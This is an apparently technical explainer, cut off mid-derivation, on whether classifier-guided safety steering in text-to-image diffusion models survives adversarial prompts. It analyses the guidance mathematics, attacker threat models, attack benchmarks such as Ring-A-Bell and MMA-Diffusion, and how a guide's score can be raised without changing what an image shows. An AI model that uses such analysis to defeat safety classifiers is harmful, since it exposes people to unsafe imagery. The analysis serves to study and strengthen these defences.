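# Does a safety classifier's guidance hold up under adversarial prompts? The robustness of gradient-based steering in generative models

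## How a classifier steers a generative model, and how the steering is tested

Classifier guidance steers a generative model's output while the model is producing it. Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and, over dozens or hundreds of steps, turn it into a picture that fits a written prompt. A separate classifier scores the unfinished picture for some property. At each step, the sampling procedure takes the gradient of that score, the direction of change that would raise it fastest, and moves the picture slightly that way. If the property is safety, such as the absence of nudity or violence, this pushes every image towards what the classifier scores as safe.

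Developers have reasons to prefer steering a model to retraining it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining an image model to forget unwanted content takes curated data and a lot of computing, and can damage the model's other abilities. It adds that people disagree about what counts as safe, which favours a safeguard that an operator can replace without changing the model. Robustness remains an open question, because users may write prompts to defeat the guidance and get a forbidden image, and a classifier's score can rise for reasons unrelated to what a person sees in the picture.

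### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. The procedure takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the start to almost 0 at the last step $T$, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. Generation reverses this process, so at every noise level the model must supply the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable.

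This direction is the score, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$. An image is a long list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions. The probability density $p_t$ over that space is high where the points look like real images with the right amount of noise and very low nearly everywhere else. The score is the gradient of the density's logarithm, so at each point it gives the direction in which the density rises fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why the score is easier to learn than the density. A density must integrate to one, which requires a normalising constant that is generally intractable. The constant does not depend on the image, so it disappears when we take the gradient of the logarithm.

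Learning the score is equivalent to learning to remove noise. During training, the network receives $x_t$ and the time $t$ and predicts the noise. Dividing this prediction by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives an estimate of the score. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt embedding $c$, an array of numbers that a separate text encoder computes from the prompt. The rescaled output $s_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ then estimates the score of images that fit the prompt.

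The sampler starts from pure noise. It runs the network to get the score, takes a small step along it, then drops to the next lower noise level and repeats. Many samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step. Na and colleagues mainly use 50 steps. Lai and colleagues describe the process as coarse to fine, with structure and detail emerging gradually as the noise goes.

The same network output gives a preview of the finished image, by a result known as Tweedie's formula:

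$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,s_\theta(x_t,c,t)\Big)$$

This $\hat x_0$, the predicted clean sample, estimates the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Early in sampling, that average covers many different images, so $\hat x_0$ is blurry.

### The guidance formula

Suppose a developer wants safe images for a given prompt. In the notation above, the wish is for samples from $p(x_0\mid c,\text{safe})$, and the sampler therefore needs the score of that distribution at every noise level. Bayes' rule gives

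$$p_t(x_t\mid c,\text{safe}) = \frac{p_t(x_t\mid c)\;p_t(\text{safe}\mid x_t,c)}{p(\text{safe}\mid c)}$$

Now take logarithms and then gradients with respect to $x_t$. The denominator does not contain $x_t$ and drops out, which leaves a sum:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c,\text{safe}) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t\mid c) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(\text{safe}\mid x_t,c)$$

The first term is the model's own score, which the network already estimates. It pulls towards realistic images that fit the prompt, whether or not they are safe. The second term pulls towards images that are more likely to be safe, and here the guide comes in, as an estimate of $p_t(\text{safe}\mid x_t,c)$. Na and colleagues start from exactly this split. In practice a developer also multiplies the second term by a guidance scale $\omega$:

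$$s_{\text{guided}} = s_\theta(x_t,c,t) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(\text{safe}\mid x_t,t)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the trained classifier, which usually does not take the prompt as input. At $\omega=0$ the model runs unguided, at $\omega=1$ the formula matches Bayes' rule, and above 1 the classifier has more weight than Bayes' rule gives it. Multiplying the gradient by $\omega$ is equivalent to raising the classifier's probability to the power $\omega$, so a larger $\omega$ increases the ratio between high and low probabilities.

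A toy case from Na and colleagues can be solved by hand. Points in a plane stand in for images. The "prompt" $c=(1,0)$ yields points in a bell curve around itself with variance 1, and the probability of being safe falls off in the same bell shape around $\mu=(1,2)$. At a point $x$, the model's score is $c-x$ and the guide's gradient is $\mu-x$. The two cancel at $(1,1)$, which is also the centre of the correct distribution of safe points, a bell curve with variance one half. A guidance scale $\omega$ moves the centre to $(c+\omega\mu)/(1+\omega)$ and shrinks the variance to $1/(1+\omega)$. At $\omega=3$, the centre is $(1,1.5)$ and the variance is one quarter. A larger scale makes the points safer, as the guide measures it, but less varied and further from the prompt.

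How much depends on the classifier being right? Most classifiers of this kind compute a raw number $z$ and squash it into a probability with the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability then works out as

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(\text{safe}\mid x_t,t) = \big(1-p_\phi(\text{safe}\mid x_t,t)\big)\,\nabla_{x_t} z$$

If the guide scores an image as almost certainly safe, the factor in front is close to zero and the push nearly disappears. This is desirable for a harmless prompt. But it also happens when the guide wrongly scores an unsafe image as safe, so an attacker who fools the guide also removes nearly all of the steering.

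Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) developed the method in its present form to improve image quality rather than safety. Their paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, credits Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and Song and colleagues with showing earlier that a classifier's gradients can condition a diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier on noisy versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used it to steer an image model towards a chosen class. With the gradients at a scale of 1, the classifier assigned the finished samples a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but on inspection they did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the samples look like the intended class. Increasing the scale from 1 to 10 lowered FID, a statistical distance from real images, from 33.0 to 12.0, but also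 lowered recall, a measure of diversity, from 0.65 to 0.44.

So even in the experiment that established the method, the classifier's score could fail to match the visible content, although stronger guidance fixed the mismatch in that case. Ho and Salimans (2022) raised the concern in general terms in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. A step along a classifier's gradient can be read as an adversarial attack on that classifier, and this might be why guided models do well on classifier-based quality measures. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls the whole guidance term the "adversarial gradient". The name fits better if it is reserved for a gradient that raises the classifier's score without changing the content as a person would see it.

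### Where the guide can act

*A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) describes the original design, in which the classifier takes the noisy image and the time as inputs and learns from labelled examples at all noise levels. This training is resource-intensive, and Lai and colleagues note that the classifier has to generalise to inputs that noise has almost wiped out. The design also rules out most existing safety detectors, which were trained only on clean images.

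To avoid this problem, one can run an ordinary classifier on the predicted clean sample $\hat x_0$ and pass the gradient back through the denoising network to the noisy image. Using the predicted sample introduces an approximation error, but it lets nearly any differentiable image classifier guide generation.

Text-embedding steering still applies an ordinary classifier to the preview, but it uses the gradient to adjust the encoding of the prompt. The update is $c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0)$, where $g$ is the safety score and $\rho$ acts as the guidance scale. Na and colleagues, who proposed the method, reason that unsafe images mostly start from prompts with stated or implied unsafe content, so the prompt is the place to correct. Steering needs more memory because gradients must pass through the network. In their measurements, a batch of four images needed 45.4 GB with steering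 and 8.2 GB without, and half-precision arithmetic reduced the memory needed for steering to 22.8 GB. *CGCE* (2025) also works on prompt embeddings, using a lightweight classifier to detect and refine unsafe ones in both image and video models.

A language model usually writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it has no noisy image for a classifier to adjust. The classifier can instead steer the model by changing its hidden states, the arrays of numbers inside the network from which it computes the next token.

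### Neighbouring safeguards

A filter also uses a classifier, but only to block prompts before generation or images afterwards. Steering alters the image and always returns one. A classifier that works well as a filter can still steer badly, because a filter needs only one correct decision per item, while steering needs a useful direction at every step, including the steps when the image is still mostly noise.

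Negative guidance steers as well, but without a separate classifier. It grew out of classifier-free guidance, the technique that Ho and Salimans introduced to get rid of the classifier. The sampler runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde s = s_\theta(x_t,c,t) + w\,\big(s_\theta(x_t,c,t) - s_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big)$$

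Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024), in *SafeCFG*, describe negative guidance as the same formula with the sign of the scale reversed. Given a text description of unwanted content, it moves the image away from whatever the model associates with that text. If both scores were exact, the difference in the brackets would, by Bayes' rule, be the gradient of an implicit classifier's log-probability, $\log p(c\mid x_t)$. Ho and Salimans warn that with learned networks it is in general not the gradient of any classifier. The method is therefore only loosely related to classifier guidance, and testing one gives limited evidence about the other. Pan and colleagues also object that negative guidance pushes equally hard on harmless and harmful concepts, and so degrades images that needed no correction.

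Concept erasure is meant to remove the model's ability to produce a given kind of content. Most methods change the weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, but some change the model's inputs at generation time and so overlap with embedding steering.

### What the attacker has to work with

Whether steering holds up depends on who is writing the prompts. The least adversarial user writes ordinary prompts and may ask for unsafe content openly or get it by accident, but uses no technique to get around the safeguard.

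In a transferred attack, the attacker takes a prompt that someone prepared on another model or against another defence and tries it unchanged. This takes almost no effort once a list of such prompts is public. It is also easy for researchers, which helps explain why papers on defences use it so much.

An attacker who can query the defended system repeatedly submits prompts, looks at the images and adjusts the prompts. An operator can limit the number of queries. An attacker with full knowledge can inspect the model and the guide, and can compute the same gradients as the defence. Either kind of access permits an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Resistance to transferred prompts is weak evidence of resistance to adaptive ones, because nobody designed the transferred prompts to get past this guide.

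Guidance is an extra term in the sampling loop and not part of the model, so someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. The measured success rates don't cover this situation. Steering can protect a hosted service, where the operator controls the loop, but a model that anyone can download keeps only the defences built into its weights, and a determined owner might be able to undo those. The two kinds of defence can work together, and Na and colleagues also test their method on a model that its developers had already retrained for safety.

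Papers often reduce all this to "black-box" and "white-box" tests, but these labels need careful interpretation. For example, part of the black-box testing in Na and colleagues uses 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from an existing collection, whereas an attacker could do much more by querying the model repeatedly.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield output judged unsafe, and the defence success rate is the share that yield output judged safe. The two add up to one when the attempts and the judge are the same. For example, Na and colleagues report a defence success rate of 0.04 for the unguided model SDXL on violence prompts, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 0.96.

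The attack success rate depends on what a paper counts as an attempt. If each image from a prompt has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a test counts the prompt as a success when any of ten independent images is unsafe, the rate is about 65% rather than 10%. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers count attempts the same way.

A high defence success rate does not show that the system is still useful, since a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would score 1. Defence papers therefore also report measures of usefulness. Na and colleagues use "prior preservation", which measures how closely the safeguarded image resembles the one the original model would have made. They also check image quality and how well images match the text, using everyday captions.

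The prompts come from a handful of sources that recur throughout the literature:

- I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a collection of prompts written by ordinary users of image models that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.
- Ring-A-Bell supplies adversarial prompts that its makers prepared without access to the model under attack.
- P4D is an automated search for prompts that expose weaknesses in a safeguarded image model.
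- MMA-Diffusion produces prompts meant to get past the safeguards of text-to-image models.
- UnlearnDiffAtk, or UnlearnDiff for short, targets models from which a developer has tried to remove a concept.

These are still the usual tests. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), two recent papers on concept erasure, both use the four adversarial ones, and *FlowErase-RL* also reports results on I2P. Both papers use ready-made prompts for Ring-A-Bell, which makes it a transferred attack. Researchers can run P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk afresh against each new defence or reuse prompts from an earlier run, and the attack's name alone does not show which method produced a reported figure.

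Researchers then have to judge thousands of images. For nudity, they usually use NudeNet, an open-source detector that draws boxes around exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. The common rule counts an image as safe if NudeNet finds none of the listed body parts.

NudeNet can also be the guide. In Na and colleagues' nudity experiments, the safety score that steers generation is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidences, and the main defence success rate also comes from NudeNet. A gradient that lowered NudeNet's confidence without changing what the picture shows would therefore count as a success. Ho and Salimans raised the same problem about image quality. Na and colleagues also report results with a different nudity classifier as the judge. Their violence experiments use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, as the guide and a separate model, OpenAI's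 GPT-4o, as the judge.

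## What the mathematics of guidance promises

If every step of classifier guidance were exact, the sampler would draw finished images from the distribution

$$p_\omega(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,g(x)^{\omega}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x\mid c)$ is the unguided model's distribution for the prompt $c$, $g(x)$ is the guide's estimate of the probability that the finished image $x$ is safe, and $\omega$ is the guidance scale. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $\omega=1$ and the guide is always right, the formula gives the same distribution of safe images as Bayes' rule.

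To find out what the sampler must do at each noise level to get there, add noise to this target and regroup the terms:

$$\int p(x_t\mid x_0)\,\frac{p(x_0\mid c)\,g(x_0)^{\omega}}{Z}\,dx_0=\frac{p_t(x_t\mid c)}{Z}\;\mathbb E\big[g(x_0)^{\omega}\mid x_t,c\big]$$

The expectation runs over all the clean images $x_0$ that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$. Taking logarithms and gradients leaves the model's own score plus one extra term, $\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E[g(x_0)^{\omega}\mid x_t,c]$. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a general scoring function. It also notes that the extra term is intractable, because nobody can directly compute the average over all those clean images.

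Even this ideal version only reweights images. It multiplies the probability of each one by $g(x)^\omega$ and removes an image entirely only if $g(x)$ is exactly zero, which never happens with a guide that ends in a logistic function. The guarantee is therefore about odds. Suppose the guide gives every safe image one score and every unsafe image another, and call the ratio of the two scores $r$. Then

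$$\text{odds of unsafe after guidance}=\frac{\text{odds of unsafe before guidance}}{r^{\,\omega}}$$

A guide that scores safe images 0.99 and unsafe ones 0.01 has $r=99$. With guidance at $\omega=1$, if 10% of the unguided images for a prompt are unsafe, the odds are 1 to 9 before guidance and 1 to 891 after it, which leaves about 0.1% unsafe. If an adversarial prompt makes 99% of the unguided images unsafe, the odds are 99 to 1 before guidance and even after it, so half the images are still unsafe. The table gives these cases and two in which the guide itself does worse.

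| Unsafe before guidance | Ratio $r$ | Unsafe at $\omega=1$ | Unsafe at $\omega=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 99% | 1/2 | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The second row is plausible. Na and colleagues measured a 96% attack success rate on unguided SDXL, which is odds of 24 to 1. At those odds, an ideal guide with a ratio of 99 would leave about 20% of the images unsafe at $\omega=1$. Even a much smaller share would be enough for an attacker who can generate many images.

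### Shifting the generator and fooling the guide

The odds formula separates two effects an adversarial prompt can have. The prompt can shift the generator so that more of the unguided images are unsafe, or it can reduce $r$ by drawing out unsafe images that the guide scores nearly as high as safe ones.

In theory, the defender can counter a shifted generator by raising the guidance scale. Each additional unit divides the odds of an unsafe image by 99, so the attacker has to make the unguided odds 99 times worse to offset it. A fooled guide is much harder to compensate for. If it scores safe images only twice as high as unsafe ones, getting from 99% unsafe down to 1% takes a guidance scale of about 13. If it scores unsafe images higher than safe ones, no scale is large enough, and raising the scale makes unsafe images more likely. For example, if it scores unsafe images twice as high, a prompt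 that starts at 10% unsafe ends at 18% for $\omega=1$ and 31% for $\omega=2$.

The safety classifier usually receives only the image, so a prompt can fool it only through the images the generator makes. An attack works only if the generator can produce images that a person would call unsafe but the classifier would not flag.

A real guide also won't give all unsafe images the same score, which limits what a larger scale can do even on an ordinary prompt. Suppose half the unguided images are unsafe. The guide scores safe images 0.9 and unsafe ones 0.01, except for one unsafe image in a hundred, which it scores 0.999. Ideal guidance then leaves 2.2% unsafe at $\omega=1$ and 1.2% at $\omega=2$, but the share rises to 2.8% at $\omega=10$ and 65% at $\omega=50$, because raising the scores to a high power favours the images with the highest scores. The average ratio between safe and unsafe scores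 is therefore not enough to predict what strong guidance will do, since the guide's worst mistakes have more effect as the scale increases.

### How far the attacker has to move the prompt

The two-dimensional example from Na and colleagues shows what shifting the generator costs. Ideal guidance there moves the centre of the points from the prompt $c$ to $(c+\omega\mu)/(1+\omega)$, with the safe centre at $\mu=(1,2)$. Say the attacker wants the steered points to centre on $(1,0)$, where the ordinary prompt puts them without guidance. Setting the steered centre equal to $(1,0)$ and solving for $c$ gives

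$$c=(1+\omega)\,(1,0)-\omega\,(1,2)=(1,\,-2\omega)$$

At $\omega=1$ the attacker has to write the prompt $(1,-2)$, and at $\omega=3$ the prompt $(1,-6)$. The attacker asks for something more extreme than the target, and guidance moves the result back to it. Because guidance shrinks the variance whatever the prompt is, the attacker's points cluster around the target more tightly than unguided points would.

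A real prompt can't be chosen as freely as $c$. In the example, $c$ can be any point in the plane, and the generator centres its output there, however far out it is. A real prompt is a string of words that a text encoder turns into numbers, and only some arrays of numbers correspond to any string. The image model has also learned from a finite set of pictures. If this limits how extreme its pictures of a subject can be, no wording will push it six times further, and an extreme request may produce a picture of something else. But an image has far more dimensions than a plane, and any of a great many unsafe pictures may satisfy the attacker. An attacker with full access can also bypass the wording and choose the numerical encoding directly. Na and colleagues test an attack of this kind, which comes closer to the freedom of the toy example.

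### The power is in the wrong place

Standard guidance doesn't add the term that Lu and colleagues derived. It adds

$$\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[g(x_0)\mid x_t,c\big]\quad\text{instead of}\quad\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[g(x_0)^{\omega}\mid x_t,c\big]$$

The two agree at $\omega=1$, but in general an average of powers is not the power of an average. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that they differ because adding noise does not commute with taking products. The sampler relies on its targets at different noise levels being noised versions of one another, which they aren't above $\omega=1$. Extra correction steps at every noise level can correct this mismatch, as can a separate network that learns the exact term, which Lu and colleagues propose.

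In the Gaussian example, with exact scores, infinitely small steps and fresh noise at each step, the standard formula puts the centre of the points at $2^{-\omega}c+(1-2^{-\omega})\mu$. For $\omega=3$ and the ordinary prompt, that is $(1,1.75)$, where the ideal formula gives $(1,1.5)$. An attacker who wants to hold the centre at $(1,0)$ then needs the prompt $(1,-14)$, compared with $(1,-6)$ under the ideal formula. A sampler that adds no fresh noise steers even more strongly. At $\omega=3$ it puts the centre on the safe point $(1,2)$ for every $c$, and at $\omega=5$ it moves the centre for the ordinary prompt past the safe point, to $(1,2.33)$.

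So the error helps the defender here, but only because the guide in this example is exactly right. The same excess force would drive images harder towards a guide's mistakes, and it can also drive them out of the range of realistic images. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from the intended distribution. In the two families of distributions it analyses, a larger scale makes the sampler draw more heavily from the edge of the target class. If the network's scores contain any error, a large enough scale takes the samples outside the range of the data. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) exactly solves a related case, for guidance without a separate classifier. There, a larger scale exaggerates the features of the class and concentrates the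 samples around the single point that the sampler would reach from zero noise.

This matters for the odds formula because the ideal distribution gives no probability to images the unguided model could not have made. Standard guidance at a high scale lacks that guarantee and can produce images that neither the generator's nor the guide's training covered.

### Scoring the predicted clean sample

All of this assumed a guide that gives the right probability for noisy images. Na and colleagues set out step by step what it takes to use an ordinary classifier on the predicted clean sample instead, a method they call Safe Data Guidance:

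$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(\text{safe}\mid x_t,c)&=\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[p(\text{safe}\mid x_0)\mid x_t,c\big]\\&=\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[g(x_0)\mid x_t,c\big]\\&\approx\nabla_{x_t}\log g\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t,c]\big)\\&\approx\nabla_{x_t}\log g(\hat x_0)\end{aligned}$$

The top line averages the chance of safety over all the clean images that the noisy one might become. This holds if safety depends only on the finished image, not on the prompt. Na and colleagues consider that assumption plausible, and for nudity or gore it mostly is. It fails when the harm depends on context, as with a portrait that may be harmless until one knows which real person the prompt named.

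The next line replaces the true probability of safety with the guide's score. The score must be proportional to the probability, but the constant factor doesn't matter because the gradient of the logarithm removes it. The scores that Na and colleagues use in their experiments do not meet this condition as they stand. Their nudity score is a negative sum, so it is never above zero and cannot be proportional to a probability.

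The third line, probably the weakest step, swaps the order of scoring and averaging. The correct procedure would score each possible clean image and then average the scores, but the workaround averages the images first and scores the result. Suppose a noisy image could still become either of two pictures with equal probability, one safe (score 0.99) and one unsafe (score 0.01). The correct average is 0.5. The average picture, however, is a blur of the two, and the guide may detect nothing unsafe in it and return 0.99. It would then hardly steer the image at all, even though half the possible outcomes are unsafe.

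Na and colleagues bound this error. If the guide's score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E[g(x_0)\mid x_t,c]-g\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t,c]\big)\Big|\le L\cdot m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the mean distance of the possible clean images from their average. As the noise goes, $m_t$ shrinks and the approximation improves. That is some comfort, but the sampler settles the broad composition of the picture early, when $m_t$ is large. The authors note that $L$ is finite for a neural network, though a finite number can still be very large. The bound also concerns the score, while steering uses the gradient of the score's logarithm. Two functions can be close everywhere and have quite different slopes, and where the score is tiny, a small error in it is a large error in the logarithm.

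Lu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. They compared the exact term with two common substitutes, a network trained to predict the average log-score and the score of the predicted clean sample, and showed that neither is exact. In their two-dimensional tests, their method did better than the substitutes, most clearly at large guidance scales. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result that the three gradients all differ.

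The last line substitutes the network's estimate of the score into the formula for the average, so the result is only as accurate as the network is at that point. An odd prompt, or an image that strong guidance has already made unusual, may give the network inputs it had little training on.

Text-embedding steering relies on the same two approximations but makes a different promise. Na and colleagues show that, for small steps, changing the prompt encoding acts like guidance with the implied safety probability

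$$\exp\!\big(\rho\,\nabla_c g_t(x_t,c)^{\top}\,\nabla_c\log p_t(x_t\mid c)\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the expected safety score of the finished image. The exponent is large when the prompt change that would raise the safety score would also make the current noisy image more probable. The expression doesn't multiply an image's probability by $g(x)^\omega$, so the odds formula doesn't carry over, and neither does any guarantee about what share of unsafe images remains.

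### A guide can be accurate and still steer badly

A filter only has to score safe images above unsafe ones, but guidance also depends on the ratio between the scores. Suppose a classifier scores every safe image 0.6 and every unsafe image 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.45 would make no mistakes. But the ratio is only 2, so guiding with the same classifier at $\omega=1$ would leave 98% of images unsafe under the adversarial prompt from the table.

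Na and colleagues tested the opposite error, a guide that is too steep. In the Gaussian example, they replaced the correct safety function, $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2)$, with $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu\rVert^4)$, which ranks all points in the same order but falls off differently. Under Safe Data Guidance, the samples then moved further from the true distribution of safe points, because the two functions have different slopes and so pull with different force. At a distance of 2 from the safe centre, the correct guide pulls with a force of 2 and the misshapen one with a force of 16. At a distance of 0.5, the forces are 0.5 and 0.25. The wrong shape therefore acts like a guidance scale that varies with distance, eight times the correct value at the first distance and half of it at the second. Text-embedding steering was less sensitive to the change of shape in this test, which is part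 of Na and colleagues' case for it.

Reshaping a guide's confidence can have only a small effect in real image models. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that giving less weight to a classifier's most confident predictions improved FID from 5.34 to 5.28. These scores measure image quality on ordinary requests, so they are weak evidence about safety under attack.

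A classifier can have nearly perfect probabilities and useless gradients. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove this by adding a fine ripple to the true probability. If the ripple has height $1/n$ and frequency $n$, it flattens towards zero height as $n$ grows, but its slope stays the same. In their test on artificial data with 50 dimensions, as $n$ went from 10 to 1,000, the classifier's error, measured as a divergence from the true probabilities, fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a ripple of height $1/\sqrt n$, the classifier's error fell tenfold and the gradient's error rose from about 4 to about 300.

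The paper also shows that a small classification error does imply a small gradient error if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ gives a mean squared gradient error of at most about $d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This guarantee gives developers a reason to train guides for smoothness as well as accuracy. But $d$ is large for images, and according to the paper, some of its smoothness conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. The guarantee is also an average over outputs that occur naturally in the data, which limits its use for robustness because an attacker looks for outputs that don't occur naturally.

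### Prompts that take the guide outside its training data

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, argue that prompting inherently creates this problem. They study toxicity filtering. Each prompt $h$ gives the language model a different distribution of texts, $p_h(x)$, but the developer trains the classifier on a fixed collection, such as forum comments, with distribution $p_D(x)$. Whether a text is toxic doesn't depend on where it came from, so a perfect classifier would work for every prompt. A real classifier has low average error over $p_D$, which doesn't guarantee low error over $p_h$.

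Zheng and colleagues use grammar as an illustration. If toxic posts on a forum tend to contain grammatical mistakes and civil posts don't, a classifier can do well by detecting mistakes, but it will miss toxic text that a language model writes with perfect grammar. They built an extreme version of this by inserting mistakes into the toxic comments for training and into the harmless ones for the test. The normally trained classifier was right on 6% of the test comments. A classifier that is wrong this consistently probably has a ratio $r$ below 1, the case in which more guidance makes matters worse.

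They also tested a less contrived shift, with prompts that nobody had designed to defeat the classifier. They trained a classifier on comments from a news platform and applied it to text by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which human annotators also judged. On continuations of sentences from the web, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.54. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts that are flagged with the share of flagged texts that are toxic.) On text from a template that asked for heated statements by people of various professions, F1 fell to 0.16. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because F1 depends partly on how common toxic text is in each set. But the gap between the classifier's stated and actual confidence also grew, from 0.10 to 0.31.

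The paper examines invariant learning as a remedy. This method trains a classifier to do equally well on several different collections of text, in the hope that it will stop relying on cues like grammar. It brought no significant improvement when the researchers tuned it on training data alone. When they tuned it on samples from the new prompts, one variant reduced the classifier's loss on the template texts from 1.02 to 0.69, but a defender facing new adversarial prompts won't have those samples in advance.

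Zheng and colleagues' filter draws texts in proportion to $p_h(x)$ times the classifier's probability of being non-toxic, which is the ideal guidance distribution at $\omega=1$. So if a prompt brings out texts or images that the classifier misjudges, filtering and ideal steering suffer equally. The specific numbers do not carry over to steering, because they concern one text classifier and an old language model. Image guides also have their own weaknesses. For example, a detector trained mainly on photographs may do worse on drawings.

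Steering also exposes a classifier to distribution shifts that filtering doesn't. A filter receives finished outputs, while a guide that works on the predicted clean sample receives blurred averages for much of the process, and then images that its own gradient has already altered. Its gradient must be right on all of these, but Zheng and colleagues measured only labels and confidence. A classifier could label a new kind of output correctly and still push the sampler in a useless direction, so if filtering results mislead about steering, they are more likely to overstate how well it works.

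## Experiments on whether the gradient changes the content or only the score

An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too faint for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The classifier's gradient shows which changes do this most efficiently. Classifier guidance uses the same kind of gradient to steer image generation, which is why Ho and Salimans remarked that it can be seen as an attack on the classifier.

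If an unfinished picture is heading towards nudity, the safety classifier's gradient might put clothes on the figure, or it might add a faint texture that stops the classifier from detecting the nudity. Either change raises the safety score, so the score alone does not show which one happened.

Ho and Salimans tested their suspicion indirectly, with classifier-free guidance. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, a small amount of it lowered FID from 7.27 to 2.43. It also raised the Inception score, a quality measure that depends on a classifier's confidence, from 82 to 158. At the strongest setting, the Inception score reached 421, but FID worsened to 21.5. The sampler did not use a classifier's gradient, so they concluded that such gains are possible without attacking a classifier. This leaves open how classifier guidance achieves its gains, since two methods can reach similar scores in different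 ways.

### What keeps the picture realistic

The generator's own score pushes samples away from artificial textures, because they are improbable in real images. How well this works depends on how sensitive the guide is to them, as a small example shows.

Let $u$ measure the content of a picture, such as how much clothing a figure wears, and let $v$ measure the strength of a texture that means nothing to a person. In unguided pictures, $u$ has variance 1 and $v$, which hardly varies, has variance 0.01. Assume both follow bell curves and the logarithm of the guide's score is $a\,u+b\,v$ plus a constant. Under the ideal reweighting from the previous section, the average of $u$ then moves by $\omega a$ and the average of $v$ by $0.01\,\omega b$, so the average log-score rises by

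$$\omega\,(a^2+0.01\,b^2)$$

If the guide is equally sensitive to content and texture ($b=a$), the texture accounts for 1% of the rise in score. If the guide is ten times as sensitive to texture, that share is 50%, and at a hundred times it is 99%, even though nobody can see the change in texture. The generator's resistance to changing the texture greatly reduces this share, but a sufficiently sensitive guide overcomes it.

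Timing probably matters as well, because later denoising steps can remove a texture that the guide adds early, but few steps remain to remove one that it adds near the end. The generator keeps pictures realistic whether or not their content is forbidden, so realism alone does not show that steering has worked.

### Ordinary and noise-trained classifiers

In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested what a classifier's gradient contains by removing the generator. They started from a random background and followed the gradient alone for 1,000 steps, aiming for a cockerel in one case and a goldfinch in another. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the accumulated changes looked like the target bird. With an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, they formed no recognisable bird.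 The difference was clear, but the comparison covers only two classes and relies on visual inspection.

They then guided a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird" with a ResNet-50 applied to the predicted clean sample. At every step they recorded the classifier's loss, which falls as it assigns the target class a higher probability, and compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of the bird. The loss swung up and down while the picture was mostly noise and then fell quickly. It also reached a low level in a run where the guidance failed to produce the bird.

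That failed run is direct evidence that a guide's score can improve without the intended change in content, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens. The paper's theory explains why it can happen. Under certain smoothness conditions, each guidance step reduces the guide's loss once the noise is low enough. The theorem concerns only the loss, so it applies whether or not the picture shows a bird.

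Shen and colleagues trace the difference between the two kinds of classifier to smoothness. Let $\ell(x)$ be the guide's loss on an image, and average it over random noise of size $\sigma_t$:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\big[\ell(x+\sigma_t\epsilon)\big]$$

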